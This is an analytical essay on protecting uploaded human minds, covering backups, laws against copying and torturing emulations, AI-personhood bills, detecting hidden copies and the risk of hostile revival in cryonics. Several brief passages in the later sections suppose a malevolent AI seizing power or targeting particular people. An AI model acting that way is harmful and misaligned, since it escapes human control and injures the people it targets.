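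The largest drawback of self-custody may be the loss of backups, since surviving accidents is a main attraction of uploading. Suppose that each backup has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 1% chance per year of being stolen, that all these events are independent, and that the uploaded person replaces lost backups at the end of each year.

| Backups | Chance of losing all of them in the same year, over a century | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
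|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 1% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.000001% | 99.3% |

Two or three backups provide nearly all the safety she can use, and further ones mostly increase the risk of theft. Encryption makes the last column less alarming, because a thief would also need the key.

Backups also conflict with rollback protection. A counter that blocks old states would stop her friends from restoring her after a fire, so someone must have the authority to override it, and anyone with that authority can also rewind her. She could require most of her trustees to agree, make them wait before restoring her, and have them publish each restoration where she and her friends would see it. The remaining risk seems worth accepting because a mind that nobody can restore would die in its first serious hardware failure.

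### Porter's suggestions

In a LessWrong forum discussion about preventing the torture of emulations, Mitchell Porter suggested making an uploaded mind physically impossible to copy. One component might be a physically uncloneable function, which Dragonsphere Report mentions as a possible defence. This is a circuit whose tiny manufacturing flaws make it respond to signals in a way no other circuit can reproduce. Engineers can use the responses as a key that exists only while the chip is on. This prevents anyone from duplicating the key, but someone who can read the decrypted mind in memory can still copy the mind.

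To make the mind itself uncopyable, engineers would have to store it in parts that nobody could read, such as analogue components that change whenever someone measures them. Nobody can build that for a whole brain. The clinic would also have to destroy the scan it used to set the components and every backup of it. The woman could then never make another backup or move to a newer machine.

Porter also suggested giving the upload an internal interface to its own experience that would make it immune to coercion, so that a hostile party could only delete it. Christiano's virtual home, where the upload controls what reaches her senses, is a detailed version of this idea, but she would also need a way to turn off pain. Like Christiano, Porter thought the defences would require heavily obfuscated code.

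Even then, "immune to coercion" is too strong. A captor could coerce her by threatening deletion if she wants to live and has no backup elsewhere. He could also threaten her son, who may not have such an interface, or pose as a friend and ask for what he wants. She would be much safer from torture, though, and that alone would make the interface worth having. But a person who can turn off any unpleasant feeling might turn off fear just when she needs it.

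Porter conceded that people who simply want someone to torture might find unprotected minds elsewhere or generate new ones from recipes. He also considered changing human nature so that nobody would want to torture, but sadists who enjoy their sadism would not volunteer. Ordinary people would hesitate too, fearing harm from anyone who remained vicious.

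## Laws against copying, running and torturing digital persons

None of these defences would help a person once a thief has copied her scan and started running it. She would depend on the police and the courts, and no country appears to have a law written for people like her. Existing laws might still cover part of what happens to her.

Suppose the woman's clinic is in Denver. She has died, and the clinic has scanned her brain but has not yet sent the scan to a host. A technician copies the scan and sells the copy to a man in Santiago, Chile, who runs her on his own computers and tortures her because he enjoys it. Her sister finds out and goes to the police in both countries.

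### The theft in Denver

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who get into computers or files without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate for money, because the act doesn't cover people who misuse data they were entitled to open. A hacker who broke in and copied an uploaded mind would be guilty under the act, but a technician whose job is to correct the scan's tracing mistakes might not be if he made the same copy.

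Federal stolen-property law may not help either. In 2012 an appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, who had copied trading code from Goldman Sachs, partly because purely electronic code didn't count as stolen "goods". Prosecutors could still charge the technician with stealing a trade secret if the scan had commercial value, but the law would treat the clinic as the victim.

Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), the first US law on neural data, defines such data as information from measuring "the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems". The clinic measured only the structure of the woman's preserved brain, which had no activity, so the scan that contains her memories probably wouldn't count as neural data. If the clinic had also recorded her brain while she was alive, to help tune the emulation, those recordings would count.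 The act also covers a wider class of "biological data", but only if someone uses or intends to use it to identify people.

Other states' laws have the same gap. California added neural data to its consumer privacy law later in 2024 and also defined them by nervous-system activity (LexisNexis, *Legislation regulating neural data picks up steam*). *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) reports that Connecticut's law, most of which took effect in July 2026, covers only the central nervous system. By mid-2026, Pluribus News had counted five such state laws, including Montana's and Vermont's, and a Delaware bill was waiting for the governor's signature.

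These are consumer privacy laws, so they mostly regulate companies. Colorado's attorney general might be able to act against the clinic for poor security, but not against the technician for what he did to the woman. It is also unclear whether a dead person still counts as a consumer under these laws. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead, although member states can add their own rules. Someone who has her brain scanned after death could therefore lose her privacy rights just before the scan creates the most revealing record of her.

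### The computer in Santiago

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Voters rejected replacement constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so the amendment survived. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and then sued the US company for storing his recordings. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

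The ruling would help the sister because the court enforced the right against a private company. Chile's constitution also lets anyone bring this kind of case in the name of the person whose rights are at stake. But a judge would have to accept that the copy in Santiago is a person, and the constitution describes people as born free and equal. If the judge treated her as data instead, he could follow the Emotiv ruling and order the man to delete her.

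A 2022 Chilean law on computer crime comes closer to covering what the buyer did. It punishes people who sell, transfer or store data for an unlawful purpose when they know the data came from a hack. The penalty is lower than for the hack itself, and it is the same whether the buyer leaves the scan on a disk or tortures her for a century. Chile's hacking offence also requires the intruder to get past a technical barrier, so if the technician used his own login, the buyer might escape punishment as well.

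Chile's new data protection law, due to take effect on December 1, 2026, lets heirs exercise a dead person's data rights. But it exempts what private individuals do with data for personal purposes, so someone who tortures an uploaded copy for his own enjoyment could try to claim the exemption.

UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Its definition of neural data includes the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, which fits a scan much better than Colorado's wording. UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy, but the recommendation isn't binding and creates no criminal offence. It also concerns devices that act on living nervous systems, not minds that run without them.

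### The treaty against torture

More than 170 countries, including Chile and the United States, have joined the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). Article 1 defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", on a person, for purposes such as getting information, punishing or coercing. Suffering doesn't have to involve a body, so simulated pain would qualify if the woman feels it. The purposes include coercing a third person, as the officials in the story did when they tortured Oren to get a key from his father.

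The treaty doesn't define "person". Its preamble refers to "all members of the human family" and the dignity of the human person. A lawyer for the woman could argue that she has a human mind, a human past and a human sister. The other side could answer that everyone who signed in 1984 was thinking of people with living bodies. A court could reasonably rule either way, and no court has had to decide.

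Even if the court accepted her as a person, the man in Santiago would probably not be a torturer under the treaty. It covers only pain that a public official inflicts, orders, consents to or acquiesces in, and he is a private citizen acting for pleasure. Article 16, on lesser cruelty, has the same requirement. The treaty would be a much better fit for the Chinese officials in the story, or for a police force that rewound a journalist to question her again.

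The sister might be able to use the requirement against the police. In 2008 the committee that monitors the treaty said that a state is responsible for torture by private people if its officials know, or have good reason to believe, that it is happening and do too little to stop it. If she showed the Santiago police a recording and they did nothing, their inaction could count as acquiescence.

In cases that do qualify, the treaty requires a country to prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer on its territory, wherever the crime took place. A country may also claim jurisdiction because the victim is one of its nationals, though the woman's nationality presumably ended when she died. Courts can't use statements obtained by torture as evidence, except against the torturer. One weakness is that the treaty exempts pain that comes only from "lawful sanctions", and a state could try to apply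 this exception to a 1,000-year sentence in a simulated prison.

### American states that deny personhood

The man could instead have rented servers in the United States. A private citizen who tortures a living person there commits assault or a more serious crime, but those crimes require a human victim. Several states have passed or considered laws that would make it harder to treat an uploaded woman as a human victim.

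| State | What the text provides | Status in late 2026 | Would it cover an uploaded human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI or inanimate objects | Law since 2022 | Probably |
| Utah | No court or agency may recognise legal personhood in AI or an inanimate object | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court | Probably |
| Tennessee | "Person" in state law excludes any software program or machine | Law since April 2026 | Yes |
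| Ohio | Software that simulates humanlike thinking is "nonsentient" and can't be a person | Bill in a House committee | Yes |
| Missouri | AI systems are non-sentient and can't be persons | Bill from the 2026 session, with no recorded enactment | Probably |
| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | House passed it 94 to 2; no recorded action since April 2026 | Probably |

None of the sponsors seems to have had uploaded people in mind. In the Tennessee House Republicans' press release *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill's backers worried about companies appointing machines as executives. But the official caption of the enacted law, in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes "a software program", and that term covers uploaded people, even if they are also more than software.

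Idaho and Utah leave slightly more room for argument, because a lawyer could say that the woman isn't artificial intelligence, since nobody designed her mind. But the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) also rules out personhood for inanimate objects, and so does the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens. In Utah, she would have to persuade a judge that she can belong to the species without having a body. Davis, writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project, reports that the group sued in January 2025 to strike down Utah's law, arguing that legislators can't dictate legal conclusions to courts.

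A state can deny uploaded minds legal personhood and still forbid cruelty to them. Animals are not legal persons, yet people go to prison for torturing dogs. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee could therefore outlaw cruelty to uploaded minds without repealing anything. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would make this much harder in Ohio because it declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law. A defendant could argue that nobody can be cruel to something legally incapable of feeling.

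Ohio's bill would also stop an uploaded woman from owning anything, which would end self-custody. It assigns all assets associated with an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so a host could claim her savings as well as her labour. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists the bill's last hearing in November 2025, and the bill will lapse when the legislative session ends this month unless both chambers pass it. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* contained nearly the same provision.

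More bills denying personhood to AI are likely. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky Democrat announced one in September 2026, which would also keep AI from serving as a shield from criminal liability. The aim is sensible, because a company shouldn't be able to blame its software for an accident. Legislators could still achieve it if they added a sentence exempting emulations of particular human beings.

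As a more general fix, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) suggests that legislators either let the laws expire after ten years unless renewed, or require a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. It criticizes the laws and bills for containing neither safeguard. An expiry date would help uploaded people even if the laws did not mention them, because the laws would come up for renewal around the time their wording began to matter.

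Until then, the woman could plan around the problem by setting up a company before her death to own her scan and her servers. American law already treats corporations as persons, and Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Idaho's and Utah's laws leave this unchanged, although Utah's sponsor said his bill limited personhood to human beings. The company could sue a thief, but only over lost property, and its directors would have much the same power over her as any other host.

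### Proposed rights

To treat emulations ethically, Sandberg starts by assuming that they may have whatever mental life the original had. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a 2013 talk in which he applied this to animals first, proposing virtual painkillers for virtual mice. This assumption, the reverse of Ohio's, would make the sister's case far easier, because the police would not have to prove that the woman in Santiago was conscious before they rescued her. If no program can feel, their effort would be wasted, but that seems a minor loss compared with leaving her there.

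In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) wanted emulated people to have strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because that hardware is in a sense their body. If a court applied ownership literally, the man in Santiago would lose his computers to the woman as soon as he started running her. A host who had bought the machines honestly would also lose them, so the rule would need to allow for ordinary rental.

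The talk also raised time-rate rights, such as a right to run at normal speed to live alongside biological people. Victims also need protection from being run at speeds they don't want. The article listed further rights its author had proposed in 2010, including rights not to be shut down, edited or experimented on against one's will, and a right to copy oneself or refuse to be copied.

Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) deals mainly with AI systems, but several of its proposals would apply to uploaded people. Bostrom and Shulman place a duty of care both on whoever develops a digital mind and on whoever causes a particular instance of it to exist. A thief who runs a stolen scan would therefore owe the resulting person the same care that a lawful host would. They also hold that a mind capable of informed consent shouldn't work without it, but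 they don't think consent is always enough, because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

They also suggest storing the states of early AI systems so that a later society can compensate them for how people treated them. Police who seized the man's computers could likewise pause the woman and store her until somebody could look after her. This would be much better than deleting her once they no longer needed her as evidence, although the police archive would then need protection from thieves.

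A right to copy oneself needs limits. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will have to adapt freedoms such as reproduction for minds with superhuman abilities to exercise them. If every copy had a vote and a claim to public support, someone with enough computers could win an election by copying herself the night before.

### What a criminal offence would need

No legislature appears to have drafted an offence of copying or running a person's mind without consent. Chile's rule on stolen data would be a reasonable model for the copying offence if it also covered data taken by insiders. Running the copy should be a separate and more serious crime, because that is when someone can get hurt. Hurting the copy should be a third crime, and the prosecutor shouldn't have to show that the copy is a legal person or that an official was involved.

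If running a stolen mind carried a 20-year prison sentence and destroying data carried two years, a captor who expected to be caught would have a strong reason to delete the uploaded person. Deleting someone should therefore carry at least as long a sentence as keeping them captive, and a captor who hands them over unharmed should get a shorter one. Police and rescuers would need legal permission to hold a copy, and perhaps to run it long enough to ask the person what they want.

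Legislators could borrow the rule in the UN Convention against Torture that a country must either prosecute a suspect or extradite them. Otherwise, a suspect could escape prosecution by moving to a country where copying, running or torturing digital persons is legal.

### Chomanski's genies

Chomanski doubts that formal rights would protect emulations, and explains why with two imaginary cases. In one, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device in the child that only Balthasar can use. It will let him change the child's mood, intelligence or personality for life, or kill the child. Everyone in this world, including Balthasar, always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar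 to accept it, because nobody will ever abuse the device.

In the other case, people are selfish and often enjoy making others suffer. Both offering and accepting would then be wrong. A child-protection office wouldn't help, because its staff would be equally cruel.

Chomanski looks for institutions that could restrain imperfect people. He rejects a ban, partly because it could hand the business to unscrupulous people on a black market. He considers licensing the people who make emulations, monitoring them and punishing abusers, but worries that the licensers and monitors would be no better than anyone else. Interest groups could also capture a licensing board. Several studies have found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments.

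He makes the same complaint about Sandberg's safeguards, because ordinary people would have to enforce them. Democratic control might help, but most voters know little about policy and may not care what happens inside a server.

Chomanski would instead let emulations choose their protectors. They could earn money, pay a security company to guard them, and switch to a rival if it did its job badly. Rivals would have a reason to look for neglected emulations, because each one would be a possible customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes by treating them well. For a mind that can't make contracts, such as an emulated dog, he would let outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages.

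His evidence counts more against central institutions than in favour of private ones. He calls his proposals schematic and cites no case in which competing security companies protected people as dependent as an uploaded mind.

### How competition could favour lax hosts

Hosts can choose between countries too. Ship owners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, often for lower taxes and looser labour rules. The owner, not the crew, chooses the flag. A host could move his servers to a country that promised never to inspect them. The woman in Santiago can't leave or pay anyone for protection, and nobody selling it knows she exists.

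Lax laws are not entirely to a country's economic advantage. In the earlier example of forced labour, an emulated worker who earns $40 a year and costs $10 to run has $30 left over if she is free. An owner who spends $2 a year coercing her, and gets 30% less work out of her, gains $16. A country that had to choose between free and coerced workers could therefore raise more tax from the free ones. But it could also give strong rights to emulations who arrive by choice while asking no questions about the copies that hosts bring with them. And if wages fell to $11, a free worker would have only $1 a year to cover both taxes and protection.

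Even if an emulation has money and a rival company is willing to take her, her present host still has to release her latest state, stop running his copy and not keep another. If he refuses, somebody has to be able to force him, and two security companies with different paying customers may disagree about who is right. Competition therefore seems a poor substitute for a criminal law that applies to every host, though a good addition to it. Chomanski is right that officials would sometimes enforce that law badly, which is a reason to let outsiders sue when they do.

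His proposal works best for people who plan ahead. He notes that if uploading preserves personal identity, they can sign contracts before uploading. The woman could have left money in her will for a company to search for stolen copies of her and pay for the care of any it found.

### Finding a hidden mind

A court can help a stolen copy only after someone finds her. Carboncopies argued that as long as emulation needs a machine as large as today's biggest supercomputers, its power use and hardware purchases should make it detectable. Such a machine draws around 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 American homes. Chomanski suggests monitoring energy use for this reason, and adds that a project that needs a large staff is hard to keep secret.

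But 30 megawatts is only 3% of the power that a one-gigawatt AI data centre uses. If the man rented space in one, its electricity bill would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would have to look more closely, and each further step would expose more about the centre's other customers.

| What inspectors examine | What it would reveal | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | The size of the computer | Small for a data centre, large for a home |
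| Chip sales | Who owns enough hardware | Companies' purchases |
| Rental and payment records | Who is using it, and how much | Customers' identities and plans |
| Network traffic | Whether someone moved a petabyte in or out | Who exchanges data with whom |
| Contents of memory | The program itself, unless it is encrypted | Everything, including the thoughts of uploads who live there lawfully |

Only the last step would show that a program was a person, and encryption could defeat it. The other steps would tell inspectors where to look, but they would often point to innocent customers because so few customers would be hiding victims. Suppose that a million customers rent large computers and ten of them are each hiding a stolen mind. A test that catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent would find nine victims and flag about 10,000 innocent customers, so inspectors would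 search more than 1,000 innocent customers for each person they rescued.

Investigators could narrow the search when they know which scan is missing. Internet companies find known images of child abuse by comparing digital fingerprints, without anyone looking at each customer's pictures. A clinic could similarly issue a fingerprint of a stolen scan. The thief could defeat a simple fingerprint by encrypting the file or storing it in a different format. People may also refuse to allow such searches on their devices. Apple announced in 2021 that it would check iPhone photos against known abuse images before they went to its cloud service, but dropped the plan the following year after protests about privacy.

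An AI inspector could read everything and report only crimes, like the short-lived police copies Hanson describes. But free uploads would have to let it read their minds to prove that nobody was mistreating them. A less intrusive rule would require every licensed host to let each instance speak privately, at random times, to an advocate of her choosing. This would catch a good deal of open abuse, but not a host who presented a contented copy and hid the others.

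Informers may find more hidden victims than machines do. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who expose fraud against their government can sue on its behalf, and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A similar reward for reporting a stolen mind, which would be a version of Chomanski's idea of letting outsiders sue, would give the technician in Denver a reason to report his buyer. It would also tempt people to plant a copy on someone else's computer and then report it.

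Enforcing these laws gets harder as computers become more efficient. If an emulation ever ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, it would use about as much electricity as two LED light bulbs. Police in Oregon used a thermal camera to detect heat from the lamps Danny Kyllo was using to grow marijuana at home, and in 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that they had needed a warrant to do so. A thermal camera would not detect 20 watts, so police would need a tip-off to get a warrant to search the house.

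## Hostile revival and the choice of brain preservation

The man in Santiago could run the woman only because she had agreed, while alive, to let a clinic preserve and scan her brain. Nobody can upload a person who leaves no preserved brain or scan, so people who fear the same fate can choose ordinary burial or cremation, but they give up any chance of waking among people who would treat them well. The choice depends largely on the likelihood of hostile revival, in which someone revives or uploads a person from a preserved brain and then harms or exploits them.

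### A bet with nothing to lose

The usual case for preservation comes from Robert Ettinger, a physics instructor whose 1964 book was the first serious proposal for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of revival. Ettinger wrote that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", because frozen people would at worst stay dead, as they would have anyway, and at best get a long new life. In game theory, this would make preservation a weakly dominant choice, one that never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. Even slim odds of revival would then justify preservation for anyone who could easily afford it.

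The philosopher Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, replies that a preserved person can end up worse off than dead. He defines a Trap Situation as one where a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person cannot end it. His present-day examples include prisoners being slowly tortured to death. Preserved people can end up in this situation because others look after their bodies, perhaps for centuries, and decide when, where and in what form to revive them.

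He thinks two possibilities are realistic enough to matter. Researchers might keep a revived person alive for agonising experiments, since such a person would be a rare source of knowledge about the past. Or a technology company might upload a customer to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed, and refuse to let its profitable residents leave. In 50 years of outside time, the customer would live through 500,000 years of unbearable tedium. He sets aside the possibility that we live in a simulation whose makers will punish cryonics customers, because nobody has any evidence for it. He also sets aside a botched revival that lasts a few painful minutes, because it is hardly different from no revival.

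Story needs only one realistic way to end up worse off than dead to show that preservation isn't weakly dominant, so he doesn't have to estimate how likely any of this is. If he is right, supporters can't answer every doubt by saying that customers have nothing to lose. Preservation may still be a risk worth taking, and Story takes no position on whether it is. In an earlier piece for the Prindle Institute (2022), he went further and called refusal "arguably the safer and better option", because an ordinary death can't lead to a trap. Refusal is certainly safer, but whether it is better depends on how much good life a person would miss by refusing, which is as hard to estimate as the risk.

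Story also objects that living in the distant future would probably change what people want. Someone from 400 BCE couldn't say whether life in the United States today would be good for them, because they wouldn't know what that life is like or who they would become by living it. People today can't judge a life in the distant future for the same reasons, though Story accepts that they might reasonably choose preservation out of curiosity.

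Ettinger told people who feared disliking the future that they could go back into the freezer, but in a trap the host doesn't let them. Story grants that a society advanced enough to revive people may also be too decent to trap them, but says that nobody can know this and that decent people can also set traps by accident. A virtual world's rule against leaving, for example, might have a generally sound protective purpose and still ruin the life of a resident from another century.

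The philosopher Tena Thau had noted the danger four years before Story. In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), she asks whether governments should pay for cryonics, encourage it or require it, and argues for such policies from a general principle of beneficence. She also argues that respect for autonomy counts in favour of the policies that seem to violate it. The possibility of traps is a more serious problem for compulsory preservation than for a private choice, because a government that preserved everyone would impose the gamble on people who would have refused it. A crueller government could also later take control of everyone who had been preserved.

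### How rare bad revivals must be

Suppose staying dead counts as 0, a good revival as 1 and a bad one as −k, so that a bad revival is k times as bad as a good one is good. Let b be the share of all revivals that are bad. Leaving aside the price, preservation is worth choosing on average when

1 − b > bk

which is the same as b < 1/(1 + k). For k = 1,000, fewer than about one revival in 1,000 can be bad.

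The chance of being revived at all isn't in the formula, because it multiplies both sides equally. Someone who thinks revival is very unlikely should care less about the decision, but the low odds don't make revival any safer for those who wake up.

The table assumes that a good revival brings 1,000 happy years.

| Bad revival | k | Bad revivals must be fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years, each as bad as a happy year is good | 1 | 50% |
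| 1,000 years, each ten times as bad | 10 | 9% |
| 500,000 years, each as bad as a happy year is good | 500 | 0.2% |
| 500,000 years, each twice as bad | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 500,000 years, each 200 times as bad | 100,000 | 0.001% |

Speedup makes k large only if bad hosts use it more than good ones. If a good host also ran people at 10,000 times normal speed for 50 years, a good revival would also last 500,000 subjective years, and k for Story's tedious virtual world would fall from 500 to 1.

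Nobody can estimate b, because nobody has ever revived a preserved person. Even if 1,000 people were revived and all of them were glad, we could say with 95% confidence only that the share of bad revivals was below about 0.3%, and that limit is still too high for k = 1,000. The count would also miss anyone revived in a private data centre.

Someone unsure about b should decide by its average, which can depend mostly on her pessimistic guess. Suppose she thinks b is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, so with k = 1,000 she should refuse, even though the lower guess is well below the limit.

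Risk aversion lowers the limit further. Someone who gives bad outcomes ten times their normal weight would need b below about 0.01% when k is 1,000. A commenter in the 2013 forum discussion *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?* seems to be such a person. He says he would still ask for cremation even if cryonics were free and signing up took a ten-question online form. He accepts that preservation may be reasonable for people who dread death more than he does, or who have good reason to expect more good revivals than bad ones.

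Other people ignore very small risks. If the chance of revival is 5% and 0.5% of revivals are bad, a customer's overall chance of a bad revival is one in 4,000. Someone who disregards risks of that size will sign up even if k is 1,000. Ignoring such risks is common in daily life but harder to defend when the harm could last 500,000 years.

### Who would revive a stranger

Friendly revivers have a stronger motive than most hostile ones. Alcor, one of the two largest cryonics organisations, counts reviving its patients as part of its mission, though it admits that it ignored that part in the past. It now wants to identify the work that nobody else will do, such as building tiny medical robots that can operate in deeply frozen tissue. A sadist or a slave owner has no particular reason to pay for this work. Supporters of cryonics often add that a society able to revive the dead could create new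 people more cheaply and would have plenty of living victims if it wanted them.

That argument about cost holds for the first copy, but once somebody has scanned a preserved brain, further copies cost almost nothing. In a 2015 forum discussion, *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one commenter imagined that anyone could download scans of preserved brains, which might make preserved people the easiest victims to find. In this scenario, children would run the scans while learning to program, other people would use them to test poker software, and search companies would make them read every page on the internet.

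The argument also fails when the reviver wants a preserved person rather than a newly made mind. Another commenter in that discussion worried about a society that punishes the dead for things that were legal when they did them, such as eating meat. Researchers developing revival methods will need someone to try them on first. In Story's example, researchers want to learn about the past, and a newly made mind knows nothing about it.

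A cryonics supporter asked forum users for the worst plausible revivals and offered two of his own. In one, a well-meaning scientist tinkers with a half-conscious mind for what feels to the patient like 1,000 years, then gives up. In the other, a rich sadist finds preserved brains legally easier to obtain than living victims. He judged the scientist 10 to 100 times more likely than the sadist. That ranking seems right, so asking who would want to torture a stranger leaves out much of the danger. If the law treated preserved brains as tissue, a research team might also run experiments on them that no ethics board would allow on living people.

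One reply is that living people already face such risks. A tyrant or a malevolent AI could take power next year, and illness could leave someone unable to escape. On this view, people who accept that risk for the sake of ordinary life should also accept it for the sake of revival. The comparison is helpful, but preservation lengthens the exposure. Suppose the chance of such a takeover is 0.01% a year. A person with 40 years to live faces a total risk of about 0.4%, and storing her brain for a century after that raises the total to about 1.4%. Most takeovers would presumably not lead to anyone reviving her, so preservation adds some danger, but less than the difference between those totals.

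Preserving a brain could put its owner at greater risk, because a malevolent AI trying to hurt a particular person would need that person's brain or a great deal of information about it. Some supporters also argue that preservation couldn't make things worse, since such an AI would simulate every possible mind anyway. But even if each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses had only two settings, no computer could run more than a vanishingly small fraction of the combinations.

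Preserved brains may also not survive a bad future long enough for anyone to misuse them. Traditional cryonics relies on regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen, which war or social collapse would probably interrupt. Hostile revival would therefore require a society stable enough to keep the tanks full, advanced enough to revive the people in them, and cruel enough to mistreat them. Newer preservation methods reduce this protection.

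### Preservation services in 2026

The most detailed recent account of the industry is Harms's *Nectome*, published in April 2026 after he visited the brain-preservation company of that name. Harms, an AI alignment researcher, wants the company to succeed and has bought two of its discount cards. He estimates that fewer than 50 people a year are cryopreserved worldwide.

| Organisation | People preserved | Price |
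|---|---|---|
| Alcor | about 250 | $200,000, or $80,000 for the head only |
| Cryonics Institute | about 250 | $28,000, without emergency response |
| Tomorrow Bio | not given | about $220,000 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | 21 | $36,000 to $59,000 |
| Nectome | none by April 2026 | $250,000, before discounts |

Harms thinks most cryonics customers are preserved more than a day after legal death, by which time the brain's small blood vessels have closed and the protective chemicals can't reach every region. Nobody knows how much of those people future technology could recover. The damage may protect them from thieves who want their secrets, but it also makes a confused or painful revival more likely.

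Nectome pumps the body with aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place, and plans to store bodies at about −30°C in ordinary industrial freezers. Its founder, Aurelia Song, won a prize in 2018 for preserving the fine structure of a pig's brain. A commenter on her 2026 post *less dead* objected that the company's new study used only five pigs, and that preservation failed in the first two because of a misplaced tube.

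Harms reports that a body treated in this way stays stable at room temperature for weeks at least. If a freezer breaks down or a company closes, someone has time to move the bodies. But the brains could also survive an upheaval that would destroy brains in liquid nitrogen, and pass to whoever takes over the building.

A change of custodian is likely over a century. Leaving aside the effects of AI, Harms puts the chance that Nectome collapses within 50 years at 40%. If a successor faced the same risk over the next 50 years, the chance of at least one collapse in a century would be 64%. Customers may still be safe after a collapse. When the storage company CryoSpan closed in 2002, other cryonics organisations took in its patients.

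But suppose that after one collapse in 100, someone sells the bodies to an abusive host. If those patients were as likely to wake as the others, bad revivals would make up about 0.6% of all revivals, which is six times the limit for k = 1,000.

Song plans to set aside enough money with each preservation to pay for 100 years of storage, invest it, and give a separate non-profit long-term care of the bodies. As of spring 2026 there was no fund, because there were no customers in storage. She wants the arrangement to be profitable enough that another company would take over the bodies if necessary. This makes abandonment less likely, but a company that takes the bodies for the money has less reason to turn down a buyer than one founded to save them.

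Song also hopes that preservation will become so common that voters demand good treatment for their preserved relatives. This would protect people much better than any company's promises, at least in democracies. Only several hundred people have been preserved so far, so this hasn't happened yet.

### Instructions to end preservation

The 2015 forum post proposed that customers list, before death, the circumstances in which they would rather not stay preserved, such as a malevolent dictator's army being about to take over. If those circumstances arose, the organisation would remove the customer's body from storage. Harms reports that Nectome already plans to interview customers about whether they want cremation if war, tyranny or AI threatens a fate worse than death, which countries their remains must never enter, and whether they would agree to uploading. He thinks this gives customers more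 control than other organisations offer.

Nobody has yet tested such an instruction, and readers of the post found several ways it could fail:

- The danger may arrive too quickly. A malevolent AI could seize control before the staff understood what was happening.
- A new law could forbid the organisation to act, and its staff might not risk prison.
- Staff could misread the instruction, or a corrupt manager could exploit a vague one. After thousands of years, nobody might understand the language.
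- The customer might be wrong about the future. One reader imagined a nuclear war followed by a world in which everyone was telekinetic, which nobody could have considered when signing.

The reader who raised the problem of vague instructions was still about 65% sure that having them was better than having none. Such instructions are most useful against dangers that build up over years in public view, such as the rise of a brutal government, but they would not stop a technician from secretly selling a scan.

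Suppose an instruction prevents a share c of bad revivals but also mistakenly prevents a share f of good ones. The limit on bad revivals then becomes

b < (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + k(1 − c)]

where b is what the share would have been without the instruction. With k = 1,000 and f = 10%, an instruction that prevents half of all bad revivals raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.18%. One that prevents 90% of them raises it to 0.9%. An instruction that prevents a larger share of good revivals than of bad ones makes the gamble worse.

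Much would depend on who decides whether the conditions have been met. A custodian may delay because cremation would end its income, or act early to spend the storage fund on something else. Independent trustees would be a better choice, with the fund going to a charity the customer had named. They would also need authority over any scan, since cremating a brain doesn't erase data already taken from it. If a scan is encrypted, they could destroy their shares of the key.

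One participant in the discussion preferred deferment, in which the custodian keeps the person in storage until conditions improve. This avoids losing a good life to a temporary crisis, but it works only while a friendly custodian remains in control. A sensible order would be to move the body to a safer country, wait there if possible, and cremate it only if a hostile party is about to seize it.

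### Choosing the form of revival

A customer could also refuse uploading and ask to wait for biological revival. If everyone obeyed, no host could copy, rewind or speed up her mind, but she might be giving up her best chance of waking. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work in preservation research, care, management or funding. On average, they gave a 62% chance that whole brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The averages were 53% for rebuilding the person with molecular machines and 23% for more conventional cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to become available first.

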